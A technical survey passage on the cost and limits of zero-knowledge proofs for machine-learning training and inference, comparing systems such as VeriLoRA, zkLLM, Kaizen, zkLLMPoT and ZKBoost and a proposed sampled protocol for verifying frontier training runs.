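Graphics processors (GPUs) get much of their speed from units that multiply small matrices of 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. Many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. Multiplying two of these numbers with 32-bit multipliers takes 64 smaller multiplications, plus reducing the result modulo p. Newer systems use numbers of 31 to 64 bits, but until recently provers did not use GPUs' matrix units.

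The prover also has to recompute the whole network in this arithmetic to get the values that go into the proof. Xia and colleagues found that this recomputation took 4 to 19 per cent of VeriLoRA's proving time. For zkLLM, which proves one pass of a text through a language model, it took up to 44 per cent.

Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the computation in ordinary training but not in these proofs, because the sumcheck prover's work grows with the number of entries in the matrices rather than the number of multiplications. For a layer of 16,384 by 16,384 weights and a text of 2,048 tokens, the product takes 550 billion multiplications, but the input, weight and output matrices together have only 336 million entries.

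Nonlinear functions have no such shortcut. Language models use exponentials, square roots and smooth variants of ReLU, which take a GPU little extra time to compute. Table lookups for these functions took 27 to 39 per cent of VeriLoRA's time.

The prover must also commit to the activations and gradients, then open those commitments at the points the verifier picks. For VeriLoRA on a model with seven billion weights, these openings took 6 seconds for a text of 64 tokens and 55 seconds for 2,048 tokens. The time grows partly because attention computes a score for every pair of tokens. For 2,048 tokens, a model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer produces 4.3 billion scores, more than half the number of its weights. The proof has to cover all these scores, which ordinary training software never stores.

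All these values take up memory. Proving one LoRA step for the seven-billion-weight model allocates a total of about 2.9 TB of GPU memory. VeriLoRA can fit this on an 80 GB GPU only because it handles one layer at a time and then reuses the space. At 13 billion weights and 2,048 tokens, memory use peaked at 56 GB, too much for a 40 GB card. Another prover, DeepProve, needed 260 GB of ordinary memory for a model with only 0.27 billion weights. Where Xia and colleagues could time data copying, it took at most 8 per cent of proving time, so a shortage of memory is more likely to stop a proof than to slow it down.

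### Checking that the weights are the published ones

A proof about a network's weights is useful only if those are the weights the developer committed to. If the published commitment is an ordinary hash, the proof has to include the hash calculation, which can take more work than the computation the proof is about.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 preprint by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, puts the widely used hash function SHA-256 at about 7,500 equations per 64 bytes, which is about 234 for each 16-bit weight. It puts one floating-point multiplication and addition at about 90. By this rough comparison, hashing a weight inside the proof takes over twice as many equations as using it once. A prover that checks every multiplication separately can spread the hashing over thousands of tokens, but for a sumcheck prover, which otherwise does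 only a little work per weight, the hash could easily make up most of the work.

Commit-and-prove systems avoid hashing inside the proof. The developer treats the weights w₀, w₁, w₂ and so on as the coefficients of a polynomial,

w(X) = w₀ + w₁X + w₂X² + …

and publishes a polynomial commitment to it. The verifier later draws a random number r, and the prover shows that the weights used in the proof give the same value w(r) as the published commitment. Two different lists of N weights can agree at no more than N − 1 values of r, a negligible share of a field with 2²⁵⁵ elements. The proof then needs roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight. *Artemis*, a system of this kind for machine learning, adds a random masking value so that the result does not leak information about the weights. *Artemis* (2024) uses commitments that can be added together, which lets the verifier combine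 the mask's commitment with the one for the weights.

Even without hashing, committing to the weights can take as long as proving the computation. VeriLoRA reports that committing to models of 3 to 13 billion weights took 156 to 554 seconds, and proving one training step took 122 to 249 seconds. DeepProve's one-off setup took at least 295 seconds, longer than its 270-second proof for a text of 64 tokens. Opening the commitment to the fixed weights adds a nearly constant time to each proof. With seven billion weights, VeriLoRA's opening took 11.5 seconds regardless of text length, which was 30 per cent of the proving time at 64 tokens and under 5 per cent at 2,048.

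LoRA suits this arrangement because the original weights never change, so the prover only has to commit to them once. In full training, every weight changes at every step, so the prover has to commit to all of them again each time.

Leaving out the link to the commitment saves time, but the proof then no longer shows that the computation used the committed weights. Xia and colleagues could change only the weights in the version of zkLLM they tested, and the proof still passed.

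### How much faster have proofs become?

Garg and colleagues' proof for logistic regression took about 4,200 times as long as training. VeriLoRA reports a slowdown of about 1,000 times for a LoRA step on models with billions of weights. This is a large advance because the ratio is smaller even though the models are far larger and more complicated.

Xia and colleagues report a much larger slowdown for VeriLoRA, between 5,000 and 11,100 times, although Wang also helped develop it. But their baseline, the time for an ordinary training step, looks too short. If a 253-second proof is 11,100 times slower, the ordinary step took 23 milliseconds. Running 2,048 tokens forwards and backwards through seven billion weights takes about 57 trillion operations, even if the weights stay fixed. At its peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second, an A100 would need at least 180 milliseconds. The baseline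 probably covers only part of the step, which makes the developers' figure more plausible.

The company Attestable claims in a blog post that it can prove inference for a model with 31 billion weights at 53 tokens per second, or about 0.02 seconds per token, on one H100. The research systems in Xia and colleagues' comparison mostly take 0.3 to 0.9 seconds per token, several of them for models a hundred times smaller. Nobody has independently reviewed Attestable's figure, and it does not cover training.

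Further gains are hard to predict from the speed-ups of individual components. Xia and colleagues made four changes to zkLLM that each looked like an improvement, but some saved a second or two and others added as much, so the total proving time only fell from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds. A system called Chimera made sumcheck eight times faster, but complete proofs only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster, because the commitments then took most of the time. TensorZKP, which uses the GPU's matrix units, reports a 36-fold speed-up over ordinary GPU code. Of the 20 hardware designs that Xia and colleagues reviewed, developers had tested only three on machine learning, all on convolutional networks.

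### From ten million weights to a language model

Kaizen's and zkDL's speeds were measured on updates of different sizes. In its usual layout for 32-by-32 images, Kaizen's network, VGG-11, takes about 153 million multiplications per image in the forward pass, while zkDL's fully connected network takes about ten million. If the backward pass takes twice as many as the forward pass, Kaizen's update on 16 images involves 7.3 billion multiplications and zkDL's update on 64 images involves 1.9 billion.

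The amount of computation accounts for only a factor of about four in the 1,000-fold gap between the proving times. The rest comes from other differences, such as Kaizen's recursion and zkDL's stacking. Neither network contains attention, which a prover for a language model would also have to handle.

This rough extrapolation covers two language models, one with seven billion weights trained on two trillion tokens, and the other Llama 3.1 405B, whose training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Training takes six operations per weight and token, half of them multiplications, so the Llama run used about 15.6 trillion tokens. The extrapolation assumes that an A100 sustains 150 trillion operations per second in ordinary training.

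The estimate extrapolates from two proving speeds. VeriLoRA takes 253 seconds to prove 2,048 tokens with seven billion weights, or 0.124 seconds per token, and the estimate assumes that this time grows in proportion to the number of weights. zkDL proves about 2.3 billion multiplications per second, and the estimate assumes that this speed stays the same.

| A100 hours | 7 billion weights, 2 trillion tokens | 405 billion weights, 15.6 trillion tokens |
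|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 160,000 | 70 million |
| Proof at VeriLoRA's speed | 69 million | 31 billion |
| Proof at zkDL's speed | 5.1 billion | 2.3 trillion |

At $2 per GPU-hour, training the smaller model costs about $310,000. A proof of the training at VeriLoRA's speed would cost about $140 million for the smaller model and about $62 billion for the larger one.

The figures based on VeriLoRA omit the gradients of the original weights, which LoRA never computes, and the work of joining the steps. But VeriLoRA's proving time rose by only 29 per cent between 7 and 13 billion weights, so scaling in proportion may overstate the figure for the larger model. The figures based on zkDL are probably too high, because larger matrices need less sumcheck work per multiplication. The true figure for extending these methods probably lies between the two rows.

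The total number of GPU-hours depends more on the number of tokens than on the number of steps. With batches of four million tokens, the smaller model trains for 500,000 steps. If committing to the new weights took five minutes at each step, it would add about 42,000 GPU-hours to the 69 million.

More processors can shorten the wait if the proofs for different steps don't depend on one another, as in the system by Sun and colleagues. With 10,000 GPUs, the 69 million hours of proving would take about 290 days. Merging 500,000 step proofs in pairs takes 19 rounds. Kaizen's chain of proofs can't be divided this way because each proof contains the previous one.

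Parallel proving does not reduce the total computation, electricity use or cost. It requires the prover to store the intermediate values of every step or recompute them from checkpoints, and each machine needs enough memory for its share of the proof. For the 405-billion-weight model, even a million GPUs would take about three and a half years at VeriLoRA's speed.

### The case that frontier training can be verified

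Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that the high cost of zero-knowledge verification comes from how researchers have built these proofs so far and is avoidable. They estimate that a deployable prototype for the largest models could exist within about 36 months and add less than 10 per cent to the cost of training. Baker and colleagues had earlier reported an overhead of about 500,000 times.

Their design differs from earlier proofs in two ways. It verifies the floating-point arithmetic that the GPU performed, whereas zkDL and Kaizen require fixed-point training, and it proves only a random sample of the computation.

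Floating-point arithmetic makes sampling necessary. To check one multiplication and addition, the proof splits each number into its sign, exponent and digits, and applies the official rounding rules to them. Sumcheck can't combine these checks, because it relies on sums that come out the same in any order, and would reject correct floating-point results. Every multiplication then needs its own 90 or so equations. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the total for one step of Llama 3.1 405B at 5.5 × 10¹⁸ equations. At the speed they assume, 1,024 GPUs would take 174 years to prove that step. (Their own dimensions seem to imply a smaller total. Three multiplications per weight and token, with 2,048 tokens, give 2.2 × 10¹⁷ equations, or seven years.)

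The protocol works as follows:

1. Before training, the prover publishes H(H(A) ∥ R(D) ∥ R(W₀)), where A is a private description of the model and training procedure, R(D) and R(W₀) are the Merkle roots of the data and the starting weights, and ∥ joins strings.
2. At every step, the GPUs hash six tables of intermediate values per layer into Merkle trees, and the prover publishes the roots in a chain. Devices that the verifier has attached to the cables between machines separately hash the traffic.
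3. The verifier signs the end of the chain and only then reveals a random seed that she committed to before training. The seed determines which steps, layers and entries she checks.
4. The prover reloads the stored weights, repeats the selected computation on GPUs and passes the values to a zero-knowledge virtual machine. The machine proves that the values match the published roots and that the selected entries follow from their inputs.

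The verifier never sees the data, the weights or the architecture, but the proof covers only some of the steps, and not every number in those steps. For a run of 100,000 steps, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest checking 10 full steps, 100 chains of six layers, 500 single layers and 10,000 single operations. These checks fall in at most 10,610 steps, so a single false step has at least an 89 per cent chance of going undetected.

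Within a table, the verifier checks 4,605 entries. If at least 1 per cent of the entries are wrong, she misses all of them with a probability of only

(1 − 0.01)⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 10⁻²⁰

However, a table of 2,048 by 16,384 numbers has 33.6 million entries, and if only one is wrong, she finds it about once in 7,000 attempts. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect the published roots and the network record to help against small changes, but they acknowledge having no theorem for changes affecting less than 1 per cent.

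The reduction from 500,000 times to less than 10 per cent therefore comes from comparing a complete proof with a spot check. The protocol provides the same kind of guarantee as commitments with partial replay, but it lets the verifier do the spot checks without seeing anything confidential or relying on a recording program that the prover controls.

Proving one full step would take an estimated seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. The suggested mix of checks would cost about $326,000, or about 0.3% of a $100 million training budget.

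The estimate for a full step covers only 2,048 tokens. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which over 100,000 steps would be about 156 million per step, or about 76,000 times as many. Every token contributes to the gradient, so proving that the gradient is the correct sum would require much longer proofs, unless the verifier also sampled tokens and accepted a weaker guarantee.

Most of the other figures are also estimates:

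| Part of the design | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making training exactly repeatable | 1.6 to 8.2 per cent more time | Measured with a 7-billion-weight Llama on eight H100s |
| Hashing intermediate values | 0.5 to 1.5 per cent more time | Estimated for improved code; the test version added 1.6 to 3.3 per cent |
| Storing the weights from every step | 81 TB per 100 steps | Calculated for 405 billion weights |
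| One multiplication and addition | 90 equations | Estimated, with a range of 50 to 150 |
| Proving speed | One million equations per second per GPU | Assumed, and possibly optimistic |
| Proof of the backward pass in floating point | None | Not yet built |

The overhead of less than 10 per cent applies to one way of splitting the training among GPUs. Developers of large models usually also divide individual matrices among the GPUs inside a machine. In that setting, the available repeatable modes reduced communication speed by 64 to 89 per cent. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose writing new software to avoid this slowdown. The verifier's network devices also can't monitor traffic inside a machine.

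Storage also grows if, after the run, the verifier may ask about any step. Keeping the weights from all 100,000 steps would take 81,000 TB. The prover can instead keep occasional checkpoints and recompute the steps between them, but this requires the whole run to be exactly repeatable.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues do not yet have a proof of the backward pass. They call it their riskiest milestone and say a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol. Their first target is a transformer with one million weights. zkDL and Kaizen already prove the backward pass for networks with ten million weights, but those networks are simpler and the proofs use fixed-point arithmetic. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which use only some of their weights for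 each token.

The design looks most convincing for claims about total computation, which some regulations use as a threshold. A developer who secretly trains on twice the declared data has to use undeclared examples in about half of the steps. If the verifier opens the inputs of seven random steps, her chance of missing the undeclared data is 1 in 2⁷, or less than 1 per cent. The network devices can also count the steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a full set of such checks would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

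No detailed rebuttal of their estimates seems to have appeared. Xia and colleagues cite the design in support of a similar idea, that developers should commit to the computation as it happens and prove parts of it later. They leave open how little computation the continual commitments could require and what detection rate a given amount of sampling achieves. They know of no published design that commits to a model's values as they cross the network. Another proposal, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, relies on re-running samples on isolated machines and keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a "tentative plan B" in case they mature.

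### Proofs that accept small errors

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that the proving work might fall by a further factor of 10 to 100 if sumcheck could tolerate rounding errors, because the prover would no longer have to prove individual multiplications. Bitan and colleagues recently developed an approximate sumcheck for single sums. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, extended it to calculations built from many layers of additions and multiplications.

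Let C(x) be the exact result of a calculation C on an input x, and y the result the prover claims. The protocol has two tolerances, Δ₀ and a larger one, Δ:

- If |y − C(x)| ≤ Δ₀, an honest prover always passes.
- If |y − C(x)| > Δ, any prover fails with high probability.

Between the two, the verifier has no guarantee either way.

An ordinary sumcheck would be unsafe with rounded numbers. With real numbers, unlike in a finite field, two different formulas can easily give nearly the same value at a random point, so a dishonest prover could shrink a large error a little each round until it fell within the tolerance. Das and colleagues prevent this by choosing the tolerance for each layer in reverse order, starting from the inputs, so that a large error in the result stays too large at every later check. They also choose all the random challenges from complex numbers of absolute value 1, where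 they can bound how quickly errors shrink.

The prover's messages take a number of operations proportional to S log S, where S is the size of the calculation. That is close to the work of the calculation itself, although it doesn't include computing the original values. The difficulty is precision. The number of extra digits that the theorem asks for grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, L. Its main term is

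L · log S · log(L log S / ε)

where ε is the chance of accepting a false result. For 100 layers of operations, a trillion operations in total and ε = 0.01, this comes to about 74,000 binary digits, before an unspecified constant. The 16-bit and 32-bit formats used in training fall far short. The theorem gives a precision that is always enough, and much less may do in practice, but nobody has shown that for a neural network.

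The result is also about how close a value is to the exact answer, while Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to verify the particular rounded values that a GPU produced. To use an approximate proof for training, someone would still have to choose a tolerance δ, but a mathematical bound on the proof's own errors would make the consequences of that choice clearer.

### Where cost is still a good reason to avoid proofs

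Jia and colleagues had good reason in 2021 to leave the training steps out of their cryptography. For a small network today, the computation required is no longer a sufficient reason by itself to leave them out. At zkDL's average speed, a prover with one GPU can prove 10,000 updates of a ten-million-weight network in about 2.3 hours, provided the developer accepts fixed-point training and a network simple enough for the proof system.

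Proving LoRA fine-tuning is also practical. At VeriLoRA's speed, proving 1,000 steps of 2,048 tokens on a seven-billion-weight model would take about 70 hours on one GPU and cost about $140. That is expensive compared with the fine-tuning itself, but a company or regulator could afford it to settle a specific dispute. The proof does not cover the training of the original model.

Known methods still require too much compute to produce a complete proof of a language model's training from scratch. At VeriLoRA's speed, which is the more favourable estimate, the proof takes more than 400 times as much compute as the training. Even if every part of the prover ran 36 times faster, the best speed-up TensorZKP reports for its components, the proof would still take more than ten times as much compute as the training.

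Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have given reasons to think that a sampled proof of a very large run could have a modest cost, but they have not yet built the prover. Developers can therefore decline to use such a proof today on the grounds that it doesn't exist. However, the cost of zero-knowledge proofs doesn't justify refusing to commit to the data, settings and checkpoints, since hashing them takes only a small fraction of the training time.

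## Can a narrower claim be proved at lower cost?

A proof has to cover every operation that its claim depends on, so a verifier who needs to know less can ask for a proof that takes less computation. Suppose a developer trained a language model on 300 billion tokens. To prove the whole run, he has to prove a forward and a backward pass for every token. To prove the finished model's loss on one 512-token text, he only has to prove a forward pass over that text, which involves nearly two billion times less computation. A more demanding claim takes more computation to prove. Liang and colleagues quote about 100 hours for Confidential-DPproof, tested on a model with only 41,000 weights, in which the prover shows that he added enough random noise during training to protect each individual record.

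### Proving how the finished model behaves

In zkLLMPoT, which Liang and colleagues released in October 2026, the prover shows what score a committed language model reaches on texts that the verifier chose:

1. The verifier decides what to measure, such as the loss, and which values she will accept.
2. The prover commits to the weights.
3. The verifier chooses the test texts and sends them to him.
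4. The prover runs the model on the texts and proves, with sumcheck and table lookups, that the committed weights give the score he reports.

The verifier waits for the commitment because a developer who knew the texts could train on them first. For the same reason, the verifier needs fresh texts for every new version of the model.

A developer could use such a proof to support a claim that further training on medical papers had improved a model. Liang and colleagues cite earlier research in which such training reduced the loss on biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99, which means that the probability the model typically gave the right token rose from about 27 to 37 per cent. The verifier can also compare the loss on texts about two groups of people, or ask for the loss on a document that she suspects was in the training data. An unusually low loss suggests memorisation, but any good model predicts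 common phrases well. Unless she has a similar model trained without the document, she can't tell how often she would wrongly accuse an honest developer by relying on this test.

Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. Verification takes less than half a second in every case. Committing to the weights takes another 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models and, at the rate they give, about half an hour for the largest. The developer does this once per model and can reuse the commitment in later audits.

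All of these figures are estimates of the time a complete proof would take. Liang and colleagues timed the main operations of a transformer separately, on made-up data of the right dimensions, and added up the results. They estimated the times for some nonlinear operations from measurements at other sizes. A complete proof for OPT-1.3B, one of the smaller models, would have to join 1,926 separate arguments, and the sum may leave out some of the work of joining them. The prover also has to commit to the model's intermediate values at every audit, and the paper gives no separate time for that.

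A single text of 512 tokens is also too short for many audits. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 2, the average over 512 tokens has a standard error of about 0.09, ignoring correlations between neighbouring tokens. That is precise enough to detect a change of 0.3, as in the biomedical example, but not one of 0.05. Proofs for 100 such texts would take between 68 and 98 minutes for the smaller models if proving time grew in proportion to the number of texts. Longer texts take more proving time per token, because the number of attention scores grows with the square of the text's length, and the softmax function, which turns those scores into proportions, already takes 56 to 64 per cent of the proving time.

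Although the "PoT" in zkLLMPoT stands for "proof of training", the protocol proves only inference, on inputs that the verifier picked after the commitment. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the proof covers neither the backward pass nor the optimiser, so it does not show how the model was trained. A developer who used stolen data can therefore produce a valid proof, and so can a thief who stole the finished weights. A backdoor goes undetected unless one of the test texts triggers it. The proof also concerns a copy of the weights rounded to fixed-point numbers, so the verifier needs separate evidence that customers are using the same model.

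Liang and colleagues compare their times with those of Kaizen, by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, which takes 15 minutes per training iteration. The comparison shows how much time proving a different claim saves, rather than any speedup in the cryptography itself.

### Proving only the last stage of training

Some verifiers care only about the final stage of training. A hospital that adapts a public language model to its own records may want to prove which records it used, without also having to prove how the public model was trained. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) propose a protocol for this case in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*. It restricts the proved updates to LoRA adapters, the small extra matrices that LoRA adds to a model.

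For each original weight matrix W, the adapters are two narrow matrices, A and B, and the layer computes

y = (W + BA)x

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the adapters have a width, or rank, of 8, then A and B together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. The prover has to prove updates only for those 65,536. Total work falls by much less than this ratio suggests, because the prover still has to prove the forward pass through the original weights and carry the gradients back through them.

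Before training, the prover commits to the starting model, the settings and a Merkle tree of the data. Each entry in the tree contains an example, its source, its licence and a hash of the program that prepared it. A sampling procedure then picks the batches. In the public version, it derives them from a shared seed, so the verifier can repeat the selection. In the private version, the prover keeps the selection secret and proves that every example belongs to the committed dataset. The prover can also prove that the selection stayed within a quota, such as at most 600 medical examples per epoch, without revealing which examples were used. Finally, the prover merges the proofs for all the steps into one.

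Akgül and colleagues tested the protocol on up to 200,000 pairs of instructions and responses, with texts of 2,048 tokens. They report that proving one step on a server with two to four graphics processors took 16.8 seconds at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16. Doubling the text length raised the time at rank 8 to 40 seconds, and hiding the batch selection added 6.4 per cent. At 16.8 seconds per step, proving 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours, and merging the proofs took another nine minutes. The final proof is about 4 MB and takes less than 0.2 seconds to verify. The approximations in the proved version raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, by 2 to 3 per cent.

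These figures need independent confirmation. The description of the experiments does not include the base model's name or size, so readers cannot tell whether the protocol is faster than VeriLoRA, which takes about four minutes per step for models with billions of weights. Some results also conflict. The text gives the saving in proving time from loosening the limit on softmax errors as 10.8 per cent, but the times in the paper's table imply about 20 per cent.

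A more serious problem is that the proof has a tolerance. The prover approximates functions such as softmax, and the protocol lets each number in the update differ from the exact result by up to

τ = δ_sm + ε

where δ_sm is the largest permitted softmax error and ε covers rounding. The default value of δ_sm is 0.003. AdamW, the optimiser in the experiments, typically moves each weight by about the learning rate at every step, and learning rates of 0.0001 to 0.0002 are common for LoRA. If the tolerance applies to the updated weights, as the paper's description implies, it is at least 15 times as large as a typical update. A prover could then steer the weights wherever he liked and still produce a valid proof, much as forgers exploited the fixed tolerance in proof-of-learning. In the tampering tests that Akgül and colleagues describe, they altered the learning rate and another optimiser setting,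 which the proof checks exactly, so these tests say little about the tolerance.

The claim by Akgül and colleagues that "violations are cryptographically impossible to hide" would be too strong even with a perfect tolerance. The Merkle tree prevents the prover from changing a licence label later, but he wrote the label himself and it may be false. With private sampling, he may also be able to try many secret seeds and keep the selection he likes best. The proof also doesn't cover how the starting model was trained. This matters less if that model is a well-known one from another organisation, because the prover then had no chance to prepare it.

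### Proving that a model is close to the optimum

For some models, the data and the loss function determine the optimal parameters, so the verifier doesn't need to check the training steps. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (2025) proposes proving only that the committed model is close to this optimum.

This works if the loss is convex, which means that it has the shape of a bowl, with no separate valleys. Logistic regression has a convex loss. Developers often add a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² to discourage large weights, which makes the bowl curve upwards in every direction by at least λ. It then has exactly one lowest point, w*, where the gradient is zero. If the bowl is steep everywhere except near the bottom, a small gradient means that the bottom is near:

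‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(w)‖ / λ

This holds because the slope along the straight line from w* to w starts at zero and rises by at least λ for every unit of distance, so at w it is at least λ · ‖w − w*‖. The norm of the full gradient at w is at least as large as the slope in this one direction.

The prover therefore has to compute the gradient only once, at the finished weights, and prove that it is short enough. If λ is 0.01 and he proves that the gradient's length is at most 0.0001, his weights are within 0.01 of the optimum. If every record's feature vector also has length at most 1, each predicted probability is within a quarter of a percentage point of the optimal model's.

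For the 262,144 records with 1,024 features that Garg and colleagues used, one gradient takes about 537 million multiplications. A proof that follows the training has to cover 537 million multiplications for every pass over the data, or about 54 billion for 100 passes. The proof of closeness covers 537 million in total, however long the training took. It also removes most of the benefit of trying a thousand random seeds and keeping the best model, since any two models that satisfy the proof are at most 0.02 apart.

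A dishonest prover can use the permitted distance to hide a few records. Suppose he declares a dataset of 100,000 records but replaces five of them before training. If no single record contributes a gradient longer than 1, the gradient of his finished model on the declared data is at most 2 × 5/100,000, or 0.0001, so the model passes. The verifier can set a stricter limit, but then the prover has to train for longer and calculate more precisely.

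Like a full proof of training, this proof does not establish who owns a model, and for linear regression a forgery takes almost no computation. A thief can invent any set of inputs and calculate the answers with the stolen model. Without a penalty on large weights, the model fits these answers perfectly, so it is an optimum for the invented data.

The loss of a deep network is not convex, so a small gradient no longer shows that the best model is near. For example, the function (w² − 1)² has zero slope at its two minima, −1 and 1, but also at 0, the top of the hill between them. Developers also usually stop training a language model while its loss is still falling, so its gradient may not be small. The method could still apply to a deep network if the developer freezes every layer except the last and trains that layer as a logistic regression. The proof would then also have to cover one forward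 pass of each training example through the frozen layers.

### Proving that each decision tree is the right one

Melissaris and colleagues still give a full proof of training, but for a type of model whose training is easier to check than to repeat. Their system, ZKBoost, covers XGBoost, a popular program for making predictions from tables of data such as credit records.

XGBoost builds a series of decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the trees before it. At every branching point, or node, a tree compares one feature with a threshold and sends the record left or right. During training, the program tries all the features and many thresholds at each node and keeps the split with the highest gain:

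gain = ½ · [G_L²/(H_L + λ) + G_R²/(H_R + λ) − G²/(H + λ)] − γ

G is the sum of the gradients of the records at the node, H is the sum of their second derivatives, and L and R stand for the left and right sides of the split. The settings λ and γ discourage complicated trees. A record with current prediction p and correct answer y has gradient p − y and second derivative p(1 − p).

Take four records in order of income, with the answers 0, 0, 1 and 1, a current prediction of 0.5 for each, λ = 1 and γ = 0. Splitting them in the middle gives a gain of 0.67. Splitting off only the first record gives 0.17. If the prover commits to a tree that splits off the first record, the proof fails, because a better split was available.

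Repeating the training inside a proof would be slow. The prover would have to sort the records through each growing tree without revealing which way any of them went, and he could not start on a tree before finishing the previous one. In ZKBoost, he starts with the finished trees:

1. He runs every record through every tree, which gives the prediction for each record before and after each tree.
2. For each tree, he adds up the gradients and second derivatives of the records in each leaf, then passes the totals up to the root, so that every node has its own totals.
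3. He proves that every split has the highest possible gain and that every leaf has the right value.

This check depends on comparing gains correctly. The larger of two numbers is found from the sign of their difference, which is given by the difference's leading binary digit. But the prover supplies the digits, and because the arithmetic is modulo p, he may be able to add p to a number, which flips the leading digit without changing the number's value in the field. A worse split would then appear to be the best. Melissaris and colleagues prevent this by choosing a p of the form 2ⁿ − 1, for which only zero can be written in two ways, and adding a small check for zero.

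They tested ZKBoost with 100 trees of depth 5, using one processor thread for each party:

| Dataset | Proving time, fast local network | Proving time, slower long-distance network | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 569 records | 19 minutes | 32 minutes | 52 GB |
| Credit default, 30,001 records | 22 minutes | 38 minutes | 61 GB |
| Forest cover type, tens of thousands of records | 53 minutes | 93 minutes | 154 GB |

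The credit dataset has more than 50 times as many records as the cancer dataset, but the proof took only 17 per cent longer. The prover apparently spends most of its time comparing splits, and the number of splits doesn't depend on the number of records. A tree of depth 5 has 31 nodes, so with 30 features and 128 thresholds per feature, the prover has to consider about 119,000 possible splits per tree.

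Melissaris and colleagues also adapted the method to random forests, in which the trees do not depend on one another. This version ran three to six times faster than Sparrow, an earlier system, and unlike Sparrow it hid the shape of the trees. However, anyone can check a Sparrow proof later. A ZKBoost verifier has to exchange messages with the prover throughout and cannot pass the proof on to a court or another regulator. ZKBoost is also limited to yes-or-no predictions and to a simplified XGBoost that lacks some features companies use, such as special handling of missing values.

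This version of the algorithm uses no random seed, so a dishonest prover cannot search for a convenient one. He can still try many datasets or settings before he commits. As with any proof of training, the committed records may also be false.

### Which proof answers which question?

None of these narrower proofs shows how much computation went into a model. An outcome proof does not cover training, a fine-tuning proof starts counting at the base model, and a proof of closeness to the optimum takes little computation because it leaves out the number of steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that regulators who use total training computation as a threshold rely on developers to report it. A full proof from a random start would give the figure for one run. For large models, the only candidate that needs little enough computation is the sampled design from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues,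 which nobody has built.

The table gives the narrowest proof for each question. Where no narrow proof exists, it gives the least demanding alternative.

| Verifier's question | Narrowest proof | What a dishonest prover could still hide |
|---|---|---|
| How does the model behave on certain tests? | Outcome proof, such as zkLLMPoT | Everything about training; behaviour on other inputs |
| Which data went into the fine-tuning? | Proof of the adapter updates on committed data | Data behind the base model; false licence labels; deviations within any tolerance |
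| Which data went into a model with a convex loss? | Proof of closeness to the optimum | A few replaced records; false records in the committed data |
| Which data went into a set of boosted trees? | ZKBoost | False records in the committed data |
| Which data went into a deep network trained from scratch? | Full proof of training, with signatures from the data's sources | Data that a source had no right to supply |
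| Did the developer train on one particular document? | Full proof, plus a proof that the document is absent from the data; a low loss on the document is only a clue | Close copies that the definition of similarity misses |
| Which algorithm produced the model? | ZKBoost for boosted trees; a full proof, such as Kaizen, for neural networks | Discarded runs with other seeds, data or settings |
| How much computation did the training take? | Proof of a random sample of the run, with outside monitoring of the network (not yet built) | Small amounts of extra training; work on machines that nobody monitors |
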